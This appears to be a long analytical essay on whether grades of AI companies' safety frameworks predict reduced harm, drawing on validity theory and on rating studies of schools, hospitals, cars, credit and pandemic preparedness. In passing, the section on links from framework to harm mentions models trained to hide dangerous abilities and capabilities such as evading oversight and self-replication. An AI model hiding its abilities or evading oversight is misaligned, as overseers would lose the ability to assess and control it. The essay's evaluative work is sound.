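Similarly, graders of AI companies sometimes assess documents but present the results as ratings of practices. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings covered only the companies' frameworks, but its website said "We rate frontier AI companies' risk management practices", as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. A press report archived in News Sniffer's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* says SaferAI described those practices as "weak to very weak". Google DeepMind objected that the ratings did not account for all its safety efforts, according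 to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

SaferAI's researchers were more careful in their longer assessment. Stelling and colleagues admit that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, and overrate one that breaks its promises. They also write that companies could substantially improve safety by adopting the best parts of one another's frameworks, assuming that "Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", a condition that the publicity left out.

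## The view that the need depends on what the grade is used to claim

Many specialists in educational and psychological testing would say that whether a grade needs outcome data depends on what people use it to claim. They would see two claims in SaferAI's work, one about what the companies' frameworks contain and the other about whether better frameworks reduce risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, even though both are based on the same score.

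### One score, several meanings

In the early 1970s, schools in California used IQ tests to place Black children in separate classes for pupils they considered intellectually disabled. The schools argued that children who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons. Shepard (2016) recounts in *Evaluating test validity* that a court issued an injunction against the practice in 1972. The judge accepted that a wrong placement did a child lasting damage, partly because the special classes focused on grooming and social skills instead of academic subjects. Shepard thinks the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other context but was not valid for deciding which children could learn in an ordinary classroom. To defend that use, the schools would have had to show that low scorers did better in the special classes than similar children did in ordinary ones.

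The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test. He counted facts about institutions, such as a school's dropout rate, as scores, so the same principle applies to a grade for an AI company. The American associations that publish the professional testing standards define validity in much the same way. In health research, *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) objects to calls for a "valid measure", because patients may respond differently to the same questions in different contexts.

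Messick's principle doesn't always require outcome data. He held that no single kind of evidence is enough to establish validity, and that none is always necessary. A researcher may have to forgo a comparison with outcomes if the sample is small, the outcome measure is unreliable or the scores are bunched together. All three problems could arise with nine AI companies and a handful of incidents. A researcher who forgoes the comparison needs stronger evidence of other kinds, and a compelling argument that this evidence justifies the intended use.

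### Writing the argument down

The testing researcher Michael Kane turned this principle into a procedure. Kane (1990) wrote in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that specialists had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but little on which evidence to collect, so they were tempted to collect whatever was easiest. He compared them to a pilot who tells passengers that the plane has lost its radio and compass but is making excellent time because of a strong tail wind. Similarly, if the real doubt is whether companies follow their frameworks, a grader won't resolve it by asking ten more experts to approve the criteria.

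Kane's remedy is to write down every inference and assumption between the score and the decision, and then to look for evidence on each, starting with the most doubtful. In his example, a college uses an algebra test to send new students either to a calculus course or to a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that:

- students need algebra to succeed in calculus;
- the test measures the algebra they need, without much error;
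- the pass mark separates students who know enough algebra from those who don't;
- the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and improves students' chances in calculus;
- students who pass the test would gain little from the remedial course.

A mathematics teacher could check the first assumption fairly well by reading the calculus syllabus. But the college can find out whether the remedial course helps only by looking at how students do afterwards. If the course doesn't help, the test may still measure algebra accurately, and a student with a low score still knows too little of it, but the college no longer has a reason to send her to the course.

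Kane (2013) draws the same distinction in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Evidence for an interpretation of a score does not justify a use based on it, and a use can fail without discrediting the interpretation. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane adds that they tend to be more useful, which may explain why graders are tempted to make them.

### Does the quality exist, and does it move the score?

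Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden objected in *The concept of validity* (2004) that this approach puts too much weight on interpretation. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. The thermometer would still be valid if everyone had a bad argument for trusting it, and a score supported by a good argument may measure nothing.

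Suppose a company rewrites its safety framework in a scorecard's vocabulary and changes nothing else. If its grade rises, the new wording caused the rise. The scorecard might still validly measure how clearly companies state their commitments, but the rise would be evidence against its validity as a measure of how they manage risk. It's also unclear whether "safety" is one attribute. A company might take great care over biological weapons and little over fraud, and a single grade for both might not measure any real attribute of the company.

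Shepard thinks the definition is too simple, because scores usually have several causes. If children do better on an intelligence test partly because they have practised similar questions, she would count that against the test's validity. She also objects that most people take "valid" to mean fit for its purpose, while Borsboom and his colleagues explicitly exclude predictive accuracy and freedom from bias. The definition therefore gives only limited support to critics who demand outcome data, since a grade could satisfy it as a measure of clear wording without predicting any outcomes.

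*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, treats the two kinds of account as complementary because one concerns what validity is and the other how researchers can draw sound conclusions. A grader can combine them by adding to Kane's list the assumption that the quality named in the grade exists and affects the score.

### From a framework's text to less harm

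Suppose an AI company says in its framework that it will test each new model for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and restrict access to any model that has it. Anyone who takes a high grade for this framework as a sign of less harm relies on six links between the grade and the reduction in harm.

| Link | Evidence that would test it | Can researchers get it before a disaster? |
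|---|---|---|
| 1. The text commits the company to a test | Two readers separately check whether the text specifies the test, its timing and the limit that triggers action | Yes, from the published framework |
| 2. The company runs the test | Dated test records, interviews with staff, an outside audit | Yes, if the company or a law gives them access |
| 3. The test detects the danger | Trials of the test on models known to have the dangerous ability, including models trained to hide it | Largely, but not for dangers nobody has thought of |
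| 4. A safeguard follows | Records of what the company did each time a model crossed the limit, or drills if none has | Yes, but there may be few cases |
| 5. The safeguard works | Attempts by hired attackers to get around it | Yes, though real attackers may be more numerous or more skilled |
| 6. Harm falls | Comparison of harm with and without the safeguard, including harm from other companies' models | For common harms such as fraud, but not for a rare catastrophe |

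Researchers can therefore learn something about the first five links without waiting for harm to occur. A grader who reads only frameworks has evidence about the first link.

Whether the test detects the danger may be the most doubtful of the five. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a score is evidence only about what the scoring checked. Public tests may not check for some dangers at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered the capabilities most relevant to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication. Companies may have unpublished tests for these capabilities, but an outsider cannot assume that those tests work.

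A safeguard can also work without reducing harm. If one company blocks a criminal, he may get the same help from another company's model. A researcher who counted incidents only at the first company would see an improvement even though the victims were no better off.

Some invented figures show how much a chain can lose along the way. Imagine that someone tries to misuse a dangerous model. There is a 90 per cent chance that the company tested the model, a 70 per cent chance that the test revealed the danger, a 90 per cent chance that the company then restricted access, and an 80 per cent chance that the restriction stops this attempt. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the company stops the attempt is

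0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45

If half of the people it stops then succeed with another company's model, harm falls by only about 23 per cent. Better tests that revealed the danger 90 per cent of the time would increase the reduction to about 29 per cent. Clearer wording in the framework would not reduce harm further unless it led the company to test more often or act on the results more reliably. The framework could earn full marks in all of these cases.

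### What a grader may claim

A grade can therefore be valid as a description of commitments but unvalidated as a forecast. A regulator looking for promises precise enough to enforce needs evidence only on the first link. A journalist who writes that a company keeps its promises also needs evidence on the second and fourth. An insurer who charges less to companies with high grades relies on every link.

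If companies with high grades later cause as many incidents as companies with lower grades, after allowing for exposure, the insurer should stop using the grades to set prices. The regulator can still use them to find enforceable promises.

A modest label does not fully protect a grader from criticism if the grader expects readers to infer a larger claim. Messick counted the consequences of using a score, including unintended ones, as part of the evidence on its validity. If parents choose a college or investors choose a company because they misread a grade, the grader has reason to correct the misreading, and a note beside the grade is a good place to do so.

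### When every link looks sound

People who insist on outcome data can reply that a chain of plausible links may still fail as a whole. Some companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that an AI model presents as fact) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. Reynolds (2026) reports in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that other researchers tested the tools and found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

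Reynolds argues that good evidence for each of two neighbouring links is not the same as good evidence for the two together. The studies may concern different systems, populations, conditions, outcomes or periods. For example, a company might test its new model for dangerous abilities in April, and hire attackers in June to test its safeguard on last year's model. Both studies could be sound, but neither shows that the safeguard will work on the new model. If the 80 per cent in the calculation above came from the older model, and the safeguard stops only 50 per cent of attempts on the new one, the overall chance of stopping an attempt drops from 45 to 28 per cent.

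Kane's approach can accommodate much of this objection, as Reynolds himself accepts. The company has assumed that its safeguard works equally well on both models, and a grader can state that assumption and ask for evidence, as with any other. Breaking the chain into links also helps locate a failure, because a grader cannot tell from a count of incidents alone whether the company skipped the test, the test missed the danger or attackers got past the safeguard.

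Still, a grader can never be sure of having written down every assumption. The critics are therefore right that, for forecasts, evidence on the separate links cannot fully replace comparing grades with harm.

### The cost of a full argument

Defenders of expert grading object, more practically, that a small nonprofit cannot audit nine companies, hire attackers and track incidents for years. Kane recognized that an essentially infinite range of studies could bear on one interpretation, so he advised researchers to concentrate on the doubtful assumptions. Shepard gives the same answer to people who find the modern definition of validity too broad to be practical.

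Checking the links in order can also save money. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) observes, about automated scoring of exams, that if an early assumption lacks support, the whole argument fails however good the later evidence is. An auditor who finds that a company never ran its promised test has refuted the claim that the test made its models safer, so nobody has to pay for a study of how well the test works.

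A grader with no access to the companies can also make a smaller claim by publishing its result as a grade for the text and listing the links for which it has no evidence. Almost anyone who can already read and score the frameworks can do this. The grader would probably get less publicity, since a ranking of documents is less likely to make the news than a ranking of the safest AI companies.

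## Whether document-based ratings have tracked results where this was tested

Researchers have compared ratings with results in several fields, with very different findings. Document-based ratings of teacher training and school standards had little or no relationship with how much pupils learned. Hospital scores drawn from patients' records predicted small differences in death rates. Crash tests predicted fairly well which drivers would survive a collision. Credit ratings ranked borrowers correctly for decades, then failed badly on a new kind of security.

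### Teacher training

In May 2015, Gary Henry of Vanderbilt University and Kevin Bastian of the University of North Carolina published an independent test of NCTQ's ratings, after NCTQ gave them its data. According to *Are the NCTQ's Preparation Standards Linked to Better Teaching?* (Sawchuk, 2015), they followed graduates who were in their first or second year of teaching in North Carolina's public schools in 2011–12 or 2012–13. They had two measures of each teacher's work, her principal's rating and her value added, which is the amount by which her pupils' test scores exceeded what their earlier scores and circumstances would predict. They compared these measures with the scores of the graduates' training programmes on 15 of NCTQ's standards.

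Vanderbilt University's *New study takes hard look at National Council on Teacher Quality's ratings* reports 124 comparisons based on test scores. Graduates of programmes that met the standards did better in 15 and worse in 5. In the other 104, any difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Some of the 20 clear differences are probably due to chance too. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time, though some also count results at a looser 10 per cent. Vanderbilt's summary does not state the study's threshold. If the standards had no effect, 124 comparisons would still produce about 6 significant results at 5 per cent and about 12 at 10 per cent, split evenly between the two directions.

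| | In favour of the standards | Against | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and Bastian's result | 15 | 5 | 104 |
| Chance alone, 5% threshold | 3 | 3 | 118 |
| Chance alone, 10% threshold | 6 | 6 | 112 |

Chance would be unlikely to produce fifteen favourable results at either threshold, so the standards seem to contain some information. It is harder to say how much, because many of the comparisons include the same programmes and teachers, and one unusually good college could skew several at once.

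The favourable results also cluster, with two standards predicting better than the rest. Sawchuk reports that programmes that collected and used data on their own graduates' results did better in six of ten tests. If those six are among the 15, the remaining standards produced only nine favourable results in 114 comparisons. The other standard that predicted well was selective admission, particularly where colleges required SAT scores above 1120 or ACT scores above 24. A minimum grade average did not help. Most of what NCTQ's raters looked for in syllabuses did not predict results. For example, programmes that met the standard for elementary mathematics did not produce teachers whose pupils did better at mathematics.

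On a few standards, programmes that NCTQ rated higher had worse results. Principals gave lower ratings to teachers from programmes that NCTQ considered strong in classroom management or in mathematics for middle schools. Henry told Chalkbeat (*New study has implications for teacher prep programs in Tennessee*, 2015) that standards for classroom management were really important and that the fault lay in how NCTQ measured it.

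NCTQ welcomed the study but interpreted it differently from the researchers. Its press release, *North Carolina Study Finds That Graduates Of Teacher Prep Programs With Higher* (misdated 2014), announced that graduates of higher-rated programmes were "more effective on average" by both measures. Kate Walsh, NCTQ's president, told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Teacher Prep Study Yields 2 Different Assessments* (2015) that there were more positive findings than negative ones, but that too much data was missing to conclude whether the standards led to more effective teachers. Her second statement is hard to reconcile with the press release's headline. Graduates of higher-rated programmes can be more effective on average even if, as the researchers concluded, the relationship is not strong. But a student choosing a college by its rating also needs to know how big the difference is.

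The exercise improved the rating. NCTQ said it would delete its standard for middle school content and give more weight to programmes' use of data on their graduates.

### How much there was to predict

A rating can track results only if results differ between the things being rated. *Rating Teacher-Preparation Programs* (von Hippel and Bellows, 2018) reanalysed evaluations of training programmes in Florida, Louisiana, Missouri, Texas, Washington State and New York City. Which programme a teacher attended typically changed pupils' scores by 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations, or 1 to 3 per cent of the gap between poor pupils and others. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a pupil's score from the average.

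Of 95 programmes compared in Texas, seven differed significantly from the average, while chance alone would have produced about five. Three quarters of the variation between programmes was noise, so the outcome measure had a reliability of only about 0.25. By the formula for how noise weakens correlations, even a perfect rating would be expected to correlate at only √0.25 = 0.5 with measured results. A good but imperfect rating, with a true correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.7, would be expected to show a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.25.

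NCTQ could use these figures to argue that North Carolina was an unfair test, but that would also weaken the case for using the ratings. If programmes hardly differ in their effect on pupils, a prospective teacher gains little by avoiding the ones with a "Consumer Alert". It is also unknown how noisy the ratings themselves are. Cochran-Smith and colleagues note that in the 2018 edition a second rater checked about a fifth of the programmes, but NCTQ did not publish how often the raters agreed.

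NCTQ accepted the finding of small differences, but argued that colleges all turn out average teachers because so few of them teach what research supports. That could be true, and if so, the few colleges that do follow the research should stand out. Von Hippel and Bellows name two exceptions whose teachers do better than average in mathematics and science, UTeach and Teach For America. NCTQ's top secondary programmes in 2018 included two connected with Teach For America, in Washington and Arizona. This counts slightly in NCTQ's favour, but Teach For America is also very selective, so its results may reflect the people it recruits more than the training it gives them.

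NCTQ still rates programmes. Its latest ratings cover how colleges prepare teachers of reading, and they drew renewed criticism of NCTQ's methods in the National Education Policy Center's *Report on Reading Instruction Falls Far Short of the Standards It Promotes* (2026).

### School standards

The Fordham Institute's grades for states' school standards provide a purer test of document reading because the graders looked only at the text. In *The 2012 Brown Center Report on American Education*, Loveless compared the grades with states' gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that representative samples of pupils in every state take. He combined each state's gains in reading and mathematics from 2003 to 2009 and adjusted them for changes in the share of pupils who were poor, had special needs or were learning English.

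These gains had a correlation of 0.01 with Fordham's grades from 2006 and −0.06 with its grades from 2000, which allow several years for standards to reach classrooms. Loveless also tested whether states that had improved their standards between 2000 and 2006 gained more, and found a correlation of 0.08.

With about 50 states, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so Loveless could have detected a strong relationship but not a weak one. His Brookings colleague Grover Whitehurst had found no relationship in 2009 either, using grades from Fordham and the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Whitehurst tried scores from four years as well as gains, and looked at white and black pupils separately.

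The main evidence on the other side came from William Schmidt and Richard Houang of Michigan State University, also in 2012. They scored each state's mathematics standards by their similarity to the Common Core and compared the scores with eighth-graders' 2009 NAEP results. Loveless describes the study in Brookings' *A Progress Report on the Common Core* (2014). At first, similarity had no significant relationship with achievement. Schmidt and Houang then examined how far each state's result was from their prediction and saw two groups of states, one of 37 and one of 13. Once they allowed for these groups, states with standards closer to the Common Core scored higher.

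Splitting states into groups can reverse a correlation. Suppose four invented states have standards that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and pupils who score 3, 4, 1 and 2. Across all four, the correlation is −0.6, so better standards seem to go with worse results. But if the first two states form one group and the last two another, the state with better standards also has better pupil scores within each group. This split may show the true relationship if the second pair is much poorer than the first, but it shows nothing if the researcher chose the groups because they produced positive correlations.

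Schmidt and Houang explained their split by noting that more than half of the 13 states were Southern and that the group was poorer, so perhaps these states had more trouble putting good standards into practice. But Schmidt and Houang found the groups by looking at the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on fresh data.

Loveless ran a test when the 2011 and 2013 scores came out. The states whose standards had been least like the Common Core gained the most from 2009 to 2013, 2.25 points. Those with the most similar standards gained 1.94, and the next most similar group lost 0.81. The 13 states that supposedly struggled to use their standards gained 2.78 points, compared with 0.77 for the other 37. The test wasn't ideal, since 45 states had adopted the Common Core by 2011 and the old standards were being replaced. Loveless was also checking a study that contradicted his own. Still,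 the ratings tracked gains no better from 2009 to 2011, when the old standards were mostly still in force.

He got a more encouraging result when he rated what states had done instead of what their standards contained. Using a survey of state officials, he classed 19 states as strong implementers of the Common Core because they had adopted it, trained teachers, provided materials and helped develop the tests. They gained 1.88 points. The 26 that had done only some of this gained 1.00, and the five that had not adopted the mathematics standards gained 0.61. States that did more gained more, but five states are a small comparison group, and the 1.27-point gap between them and the strong implementers is only about 0.035 standard deviations.

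### Comparing states with themselves

States with good standards differ from other states in many ways, and any of these differences could hide a benefit from the standards. Goodman (2012), in *Gold Standards?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing each state with itself over time. He tested whether states whose standards improved between one round of grades and the next then had NAEP gains larger than the national trend. This method removes the effect of anything constant about a state, such as a long tradition of good schools. He used scores from 1994 to 2011 and grades from both Fordham and the teachers' union.

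Without this precaution, better standards went with slightly lower scores, but the relationship disappeared once it was included. Goodman's estimates were precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than 0.02 standard deviations from a large improvement in standards. Allowing one, two or three years for the new standards to take effect did not change the result.

Goodman did find a benefit for eighth-graders in states with low scores. When the union's grade for mathematics standards rose by one standard deviation, their mathematics scores rose by 0.027, and the weakest pupils gained about twice as much as the strongest. A clear text would plausibly help most where teaching is otherwise poor. But Goodman examined two sets of grades, two subjects, two age groups and two kinds of state, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The benefit appeared in mathematics with the union's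 grades but mainly in English with Fordham's.

Goodman's most damaging finding is that the two graders agreed only weakly about which states had good standards, with a coefficient below 0.3 on a scale where identical grades would give 1. They hardly agreed at all about which states had improved. If both were trying to measure the same quality, at least one of them measured it badly. Goodman thinks it plausible that the quality of a text may matter even though neither grade captures it. That doesn't support relying on the grades, because a governor who rewrites her state's standards to get a better grade from Fordham is acting on the published grade, including its errors, and that grade did not predict results.

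### Standards as one part of a system

Marc Tucker, who had long argued for national standards, complained that Loveless had asked the wrong question. In *How the Brown Center Report Got it Wrong*, Tucker (2012) wrote that in the countries with the best schools, standards are part of a system of interdependent courses, examinations and teacher training. This expands on the reply that good standards are necessary but not sufficient.

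Tucker may well be right about how schools improve, but his account also explains why a grade for the text alone would not predict results. His evidence is also incomplete, because he says that every country with successful schools has followed this approach but leaves open how many countries with unsuccessful schools have too. Loveless cites opponents of the Common Core who pointed out that most countries have national standards and that the few without them, such as Canada and Germany, have both impressive and unimpressive scores.

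A test of Tucker's claim would compare states that have both good standards and a matching system with states that have only one or neither. Loveless's count of implementers comes closest to this, and it found a small difference in the expected direction. Daniel Hamlin and Paul Peterson, in Education Next (2018), studied how strictly states marked their own exams by comparing the share of pupils who passed with the share who reached NAEP's level. States became much stricter between 2009 and 2017, but those that tightened their marking most did not improve more than the others. Hamlin and Peterson warn that the recession, falling school budgets or a delay in the effects could have hidden a benefit.

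### Hospitals

Hospital ratings based on what staff did for patients have been tested against death rates. In 2004 the American government was collecting figures on whether hospitals gave recommended treatments, such as aspirin for a heart attack and prompt antibiotics for pneumonia, and it soon began publishing them on a website called Hospital Compare. *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (2006), by Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow, compared scores on ten measures, covering heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, with deaths among elderly patients at 3,657 hospitals. The comparison adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were.

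Werner and Bradlow compared a hospital that scored better than three quarters of the others with one that scored better than only a quarter. For heart attacks, the death rate at the higher-scoring hospital was 0.6 percentage points lower within 30 days and 1.2 points lower within a year. The differences were 0.1 to 0.2 points for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia. They called these differences small and asked for measures more closely linked to outcomes.

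Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in another 2006 study, of heart attack care at 962 hospitals. The treatment scores together explained 6 per cent of the variation in hospitals' death rates, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

The result was weak even though medicine had already done the research that Donabedian asked for. A practice that saves many lives can still be a poor guide to which hospitals are safer when nearly all of them follow it. In a trial of more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988, 9.4 per cent of those who took aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 11.8 per cent of those who did not. Aspirin therefore saves about 2.4 lives per 100 patients. If one hospital gives it to 98 per cent of its patients and another to 88 per cent, that gap should make their death rates differ by only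 0.10 × 2.4 = 0.24 percentage points.

A small difference may also be worth achieving, since a gap of 0.6 percentage points is 60 deaths among 10,000 heart attack patients. A health department could reasonably push every hospital to raise its score, while a patient choosing between two hospitals should give more weight to other information, such as how far away they are. Part of the gap may not come from the treatments, since hospitals that give aspirin more reliably are probably more careful in other ways.

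### Crash tests

Since the late 1970s, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has driven new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour. Instruments in crash-test dummies record the forces on the head, chest and thighs. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), by Charles Kahane of NHTSA, examines whether these readings predicted deaths on real roads.

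Kahane used about 400 fatal head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore seat belts, and compared the drivers within each collision. Raw death counts would have misled him because they also depend on who drives each model, and a safe car with reckless drivers can have a terrible record. Drivers in the same collision shared the road, weather and moment of impact. He still had to allow for the cars' weights, because people in the heavier car usually fare better, and for the drivers' age and sex.

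When two cars of the same weight collided, the driver of the car with a good test result was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor one. The cars' overall record on the road also improved over the years as their test results improved.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crash-tests cars and grades them as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its frontal test involves only part of the car's front, as many real collisions do. Charles Farmer of the institute reported in 2005 that in head-on crashes between vehicles of similar weight, drivers of vehicles rated good were about 74 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund studied the institute's side-impact ratings in 2011 and found that when cars were struck on the driver's side, drivers of those rated good were 70 per cent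 less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. The figure was 64 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 49 per cent for those rated marginal, so the intermediate grades were also in the right order.

NHTSA and the institute were checking their own tests, so both had an interest in a good result. But the data on deaths came from public records that neither had produced, and the effects were large. The institute has also used real crashes to find out what its tests missed. When its researchers examined crashes that seriously injured people in cars with a good frontal rating, about a quarter involved only the outer edge of the car's front. In 2012 the institute introduced a test for this type of crash.

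These successes are weak evidence for document-based ratings, because the ratings came from measuring what happened to a dummy in a crash, not from grading the manufacturers' safety policies. A crash test closely imitates the outcome itself. A rating based on the manufacturers' design manuals might have done much worse.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Analysts at agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) read a company's accounts, question its managers and assign a grade from AAA down to C or D. Their work depends heavily on documents, though auditors have usually checked the most important ones. The agencies also publish how many borrowers at each grade later default, which few other graders do.

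S&P's credit ratings have ranked companies well by their risk of default. In its records, which go back to 1981 and include more than 3,000 defaults, fewer than 1 per cent of companies rated A or better defaulted within five years. The figure was between 1 and 2 per cent for companies rated BBB, around 7 per cent for BB, around 17 per cent for B and nearly half for those rated CCC or below. Default rates at a given grade rise in recessions, so grades are a better guide to which companies are riskier than to exactly how likely a company is to default.

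In the 2000s, the credit rating agencies gave the same letter grades to securities backed by thousands of home loans. Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

The worst failures were among collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks often built from the riskier pieces of other mortgage securities. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that S&P had put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 per cent. About 28 per cent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

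The agencies had misjudged how likely the loans were to default together. Suppose a security loses money only if three home loans all default, and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. If the loans are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they only ever default together, because all three depend on house prices, it is one in ten. An analyst who judged each loan correctly but wrongly assumed they were independent would underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of 100. Companies also fail together to some extent, but the rating of a single company depends much less on estimating this correctly.

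Ratings have a better record on simpler mortgage securities. A downgrade is only the same agency's revised opinion, and many downgraded securities still repaid most of their money. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig instead traced the payments on American mortgage securities issued up to 2008, excluding those with government backing. The AAA-rated securities in the study had lost 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013, which is poor for the highest grade but far from a collapse.

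The credit rating agencies had decades of evidence that AAA meant very safe, but nearly all of it was about the debt of companies and governments. It gave investors little reason to think that AAA meant the same thing on a collateralized debt obligation. A grader who starts rating a new kind of thing has to check again whether the ratings track results.

### When a check can succeed

| What graders rated, and from what | Outcome | Cases | Result |
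|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher training, from syllabuses and other documents | Pupils' test scores | 124 comparisons in one state | 15 for the ratings, 5 against, 104 no clear difference |
| School standards, from their text | Gains on NAEP, 2003–2009 | About 50 states | Correlations from −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Hospitals, from patients' records | Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 3,657 hospitals | 0.6 points lower at high-scoring hospitals |
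| Cars, from a crash into a barrier | Drivers' deaths in head-on collisions | About 400 collisions | Risk 20 to 25% lower in better cars |
| Companies, from accounts and interviews | Default within five years | More than 3,000 defaults | Under 1% for A or better, nearly half for CCC or below |
| CDOs rated AAA, from models of home loans | Default within five years | CDOs from before the 2008 crisis | About 28%, against a forecast of 0.12% |

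Four conditions seem to separate the clear results from the unclear ones. These conditions are best treated as reasonable guesses, because anyone can find a pattern in five fields after seeing the results, as Schmidt and Houang did with their states.

Ratings are easier to test against results when there are many events, because the number of deaths or defaults varies by chance by roughly its own square root. Suppose well-rated and poorly rated cars drive the same distance, and 10 people die in the first group and 13 in the second. The gap is 3, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of √(10 + 13) ≈ 5. With 1,000 and 1,300 deaths, the gap is 300, and chance would typically produce only about 48. Credit agencies had thousands of defaults to work with. Loveless had millions of pupils but only about 50 graded texts, so more pupils would not have helped him test the ratings.

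Ratings are easier to check when results arrive quickly. Some companies default every year, so a credit rating agency soon learns if its grades are becoming less accurate. The agencies had far less experience with CDOs, and most of it came from years of rising house prices, when even bad loans rarely failed because the borrower could sell the house. The first real test came after investors had already bought the securities. Feedback on school standards is also slow, because a standard may take years to affect lessons, and by then the state has often replaced it.

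NHTSA crashed a particular car model and then counted deaths in that model, so its rating and its outcome data covered the same unit. Fordham gave one grade to a whole state, but Loveless points out that NAEP scores vary four to five times as much among pupils within states as they do among states. A state's grade therefore can't explain most of the differences in how much children learn.

Ratings seem more likely to track results when few steps separate what is rated from the outcome. The strength of a car's frame directly affects how badly the driver's chest is injured in a crash. A college's syllabus affects a child's test score only through the lecturer, the student teacher, the school that hires her and the child. Chalkbeat's *A new study shows why it's so hard to improve teacher preparation* describes "two degrees of separation" between a training programme and pupils' tests, and a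 rating based on the syllabus adds another. The length of the path probably also explains why the hospital scores did only modestly well, even though there were many deaths to count, results came quickly, and scores and deaths were measured for the same unit. A patient's survival depends on much besides the ten treatments that the government counted.

Many events, quick feedback and a matching unit mostly make it easier to detect any relationship between ratings and outcomes, while a short path to the outcome makes that relationship stronger. Where outcomes are few or slow, a null result may therefore mean only that the study could not have detected a relationship. Goodman's study could have detected even a very small benefit, so its null result counts heavily against the grades.

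Graders can test their ratings sooner by choosing an outcome that what they rate affects more directly. NCTQ, for example, could send observers into new teachers' classrooms to see whether those from programmes with high marks for classroom management keep better order. This would give an answer within a term, instead of after a year's mathematics scores. But it would show only whether the training improved how teachers manage their classrooms, not whether their pupils learned more.

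## Pandemic preparedness scores and the question of a bad rating or a bad outcome measure

Researchers who compared countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index with their COVID-19 deaths reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured the deaths differently. The pandemic should have been a good test of the index, since millions of people died, most of them within two years, and officials counted deaths in the same countries the index had already scored.

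### The first comparisons

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, developed the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index's questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions and infrastructure. In 2019 the average country scored 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

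Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The index had a correlation of 0.31 with deaths, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more of them. The Joint External Evaluation, the WHO assessment by outside experts, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The two ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other, which shows that graders can agree closely even when neither rating is associated with fewer reported deaths. Baum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the index and reported deaths as of 19 October. Vietnam, ranked 50th, and New Zealand, ranked 35th, were doing far better than the two top-ranked countries.

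Haider and colleagues also tried an outcome that preparedness should affect more directly, the time a country took to detect its first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had detected one. Countries with more air passengers from the affected Chinese cities detected theirs sooner, and preparedness scores did little to improve predictions of detection time. But a country cannot detect a virus before it arrives, so this outcome partly measured air travel from those cities.

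Baum and colleagues blamed the index and gave ten reasons for its failure, including that it overlooked inequality within countries, social protection such as sick pay, and the gap between having a capacity and using it. Haider and colleagues had already found a reason to suspect the outcome measure too. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths, and after they adjusted for age, the index no longer predicted either more or fewer deaths.

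The correlation also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries with roughly similar age structures. In July 2020 the correlation between their preparedness scores and reported death rates was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of the year, and was −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. In Vietnam, an early success, daily cases mostly stayed in single digits until April 2021 but exceeded 13,000 by September.

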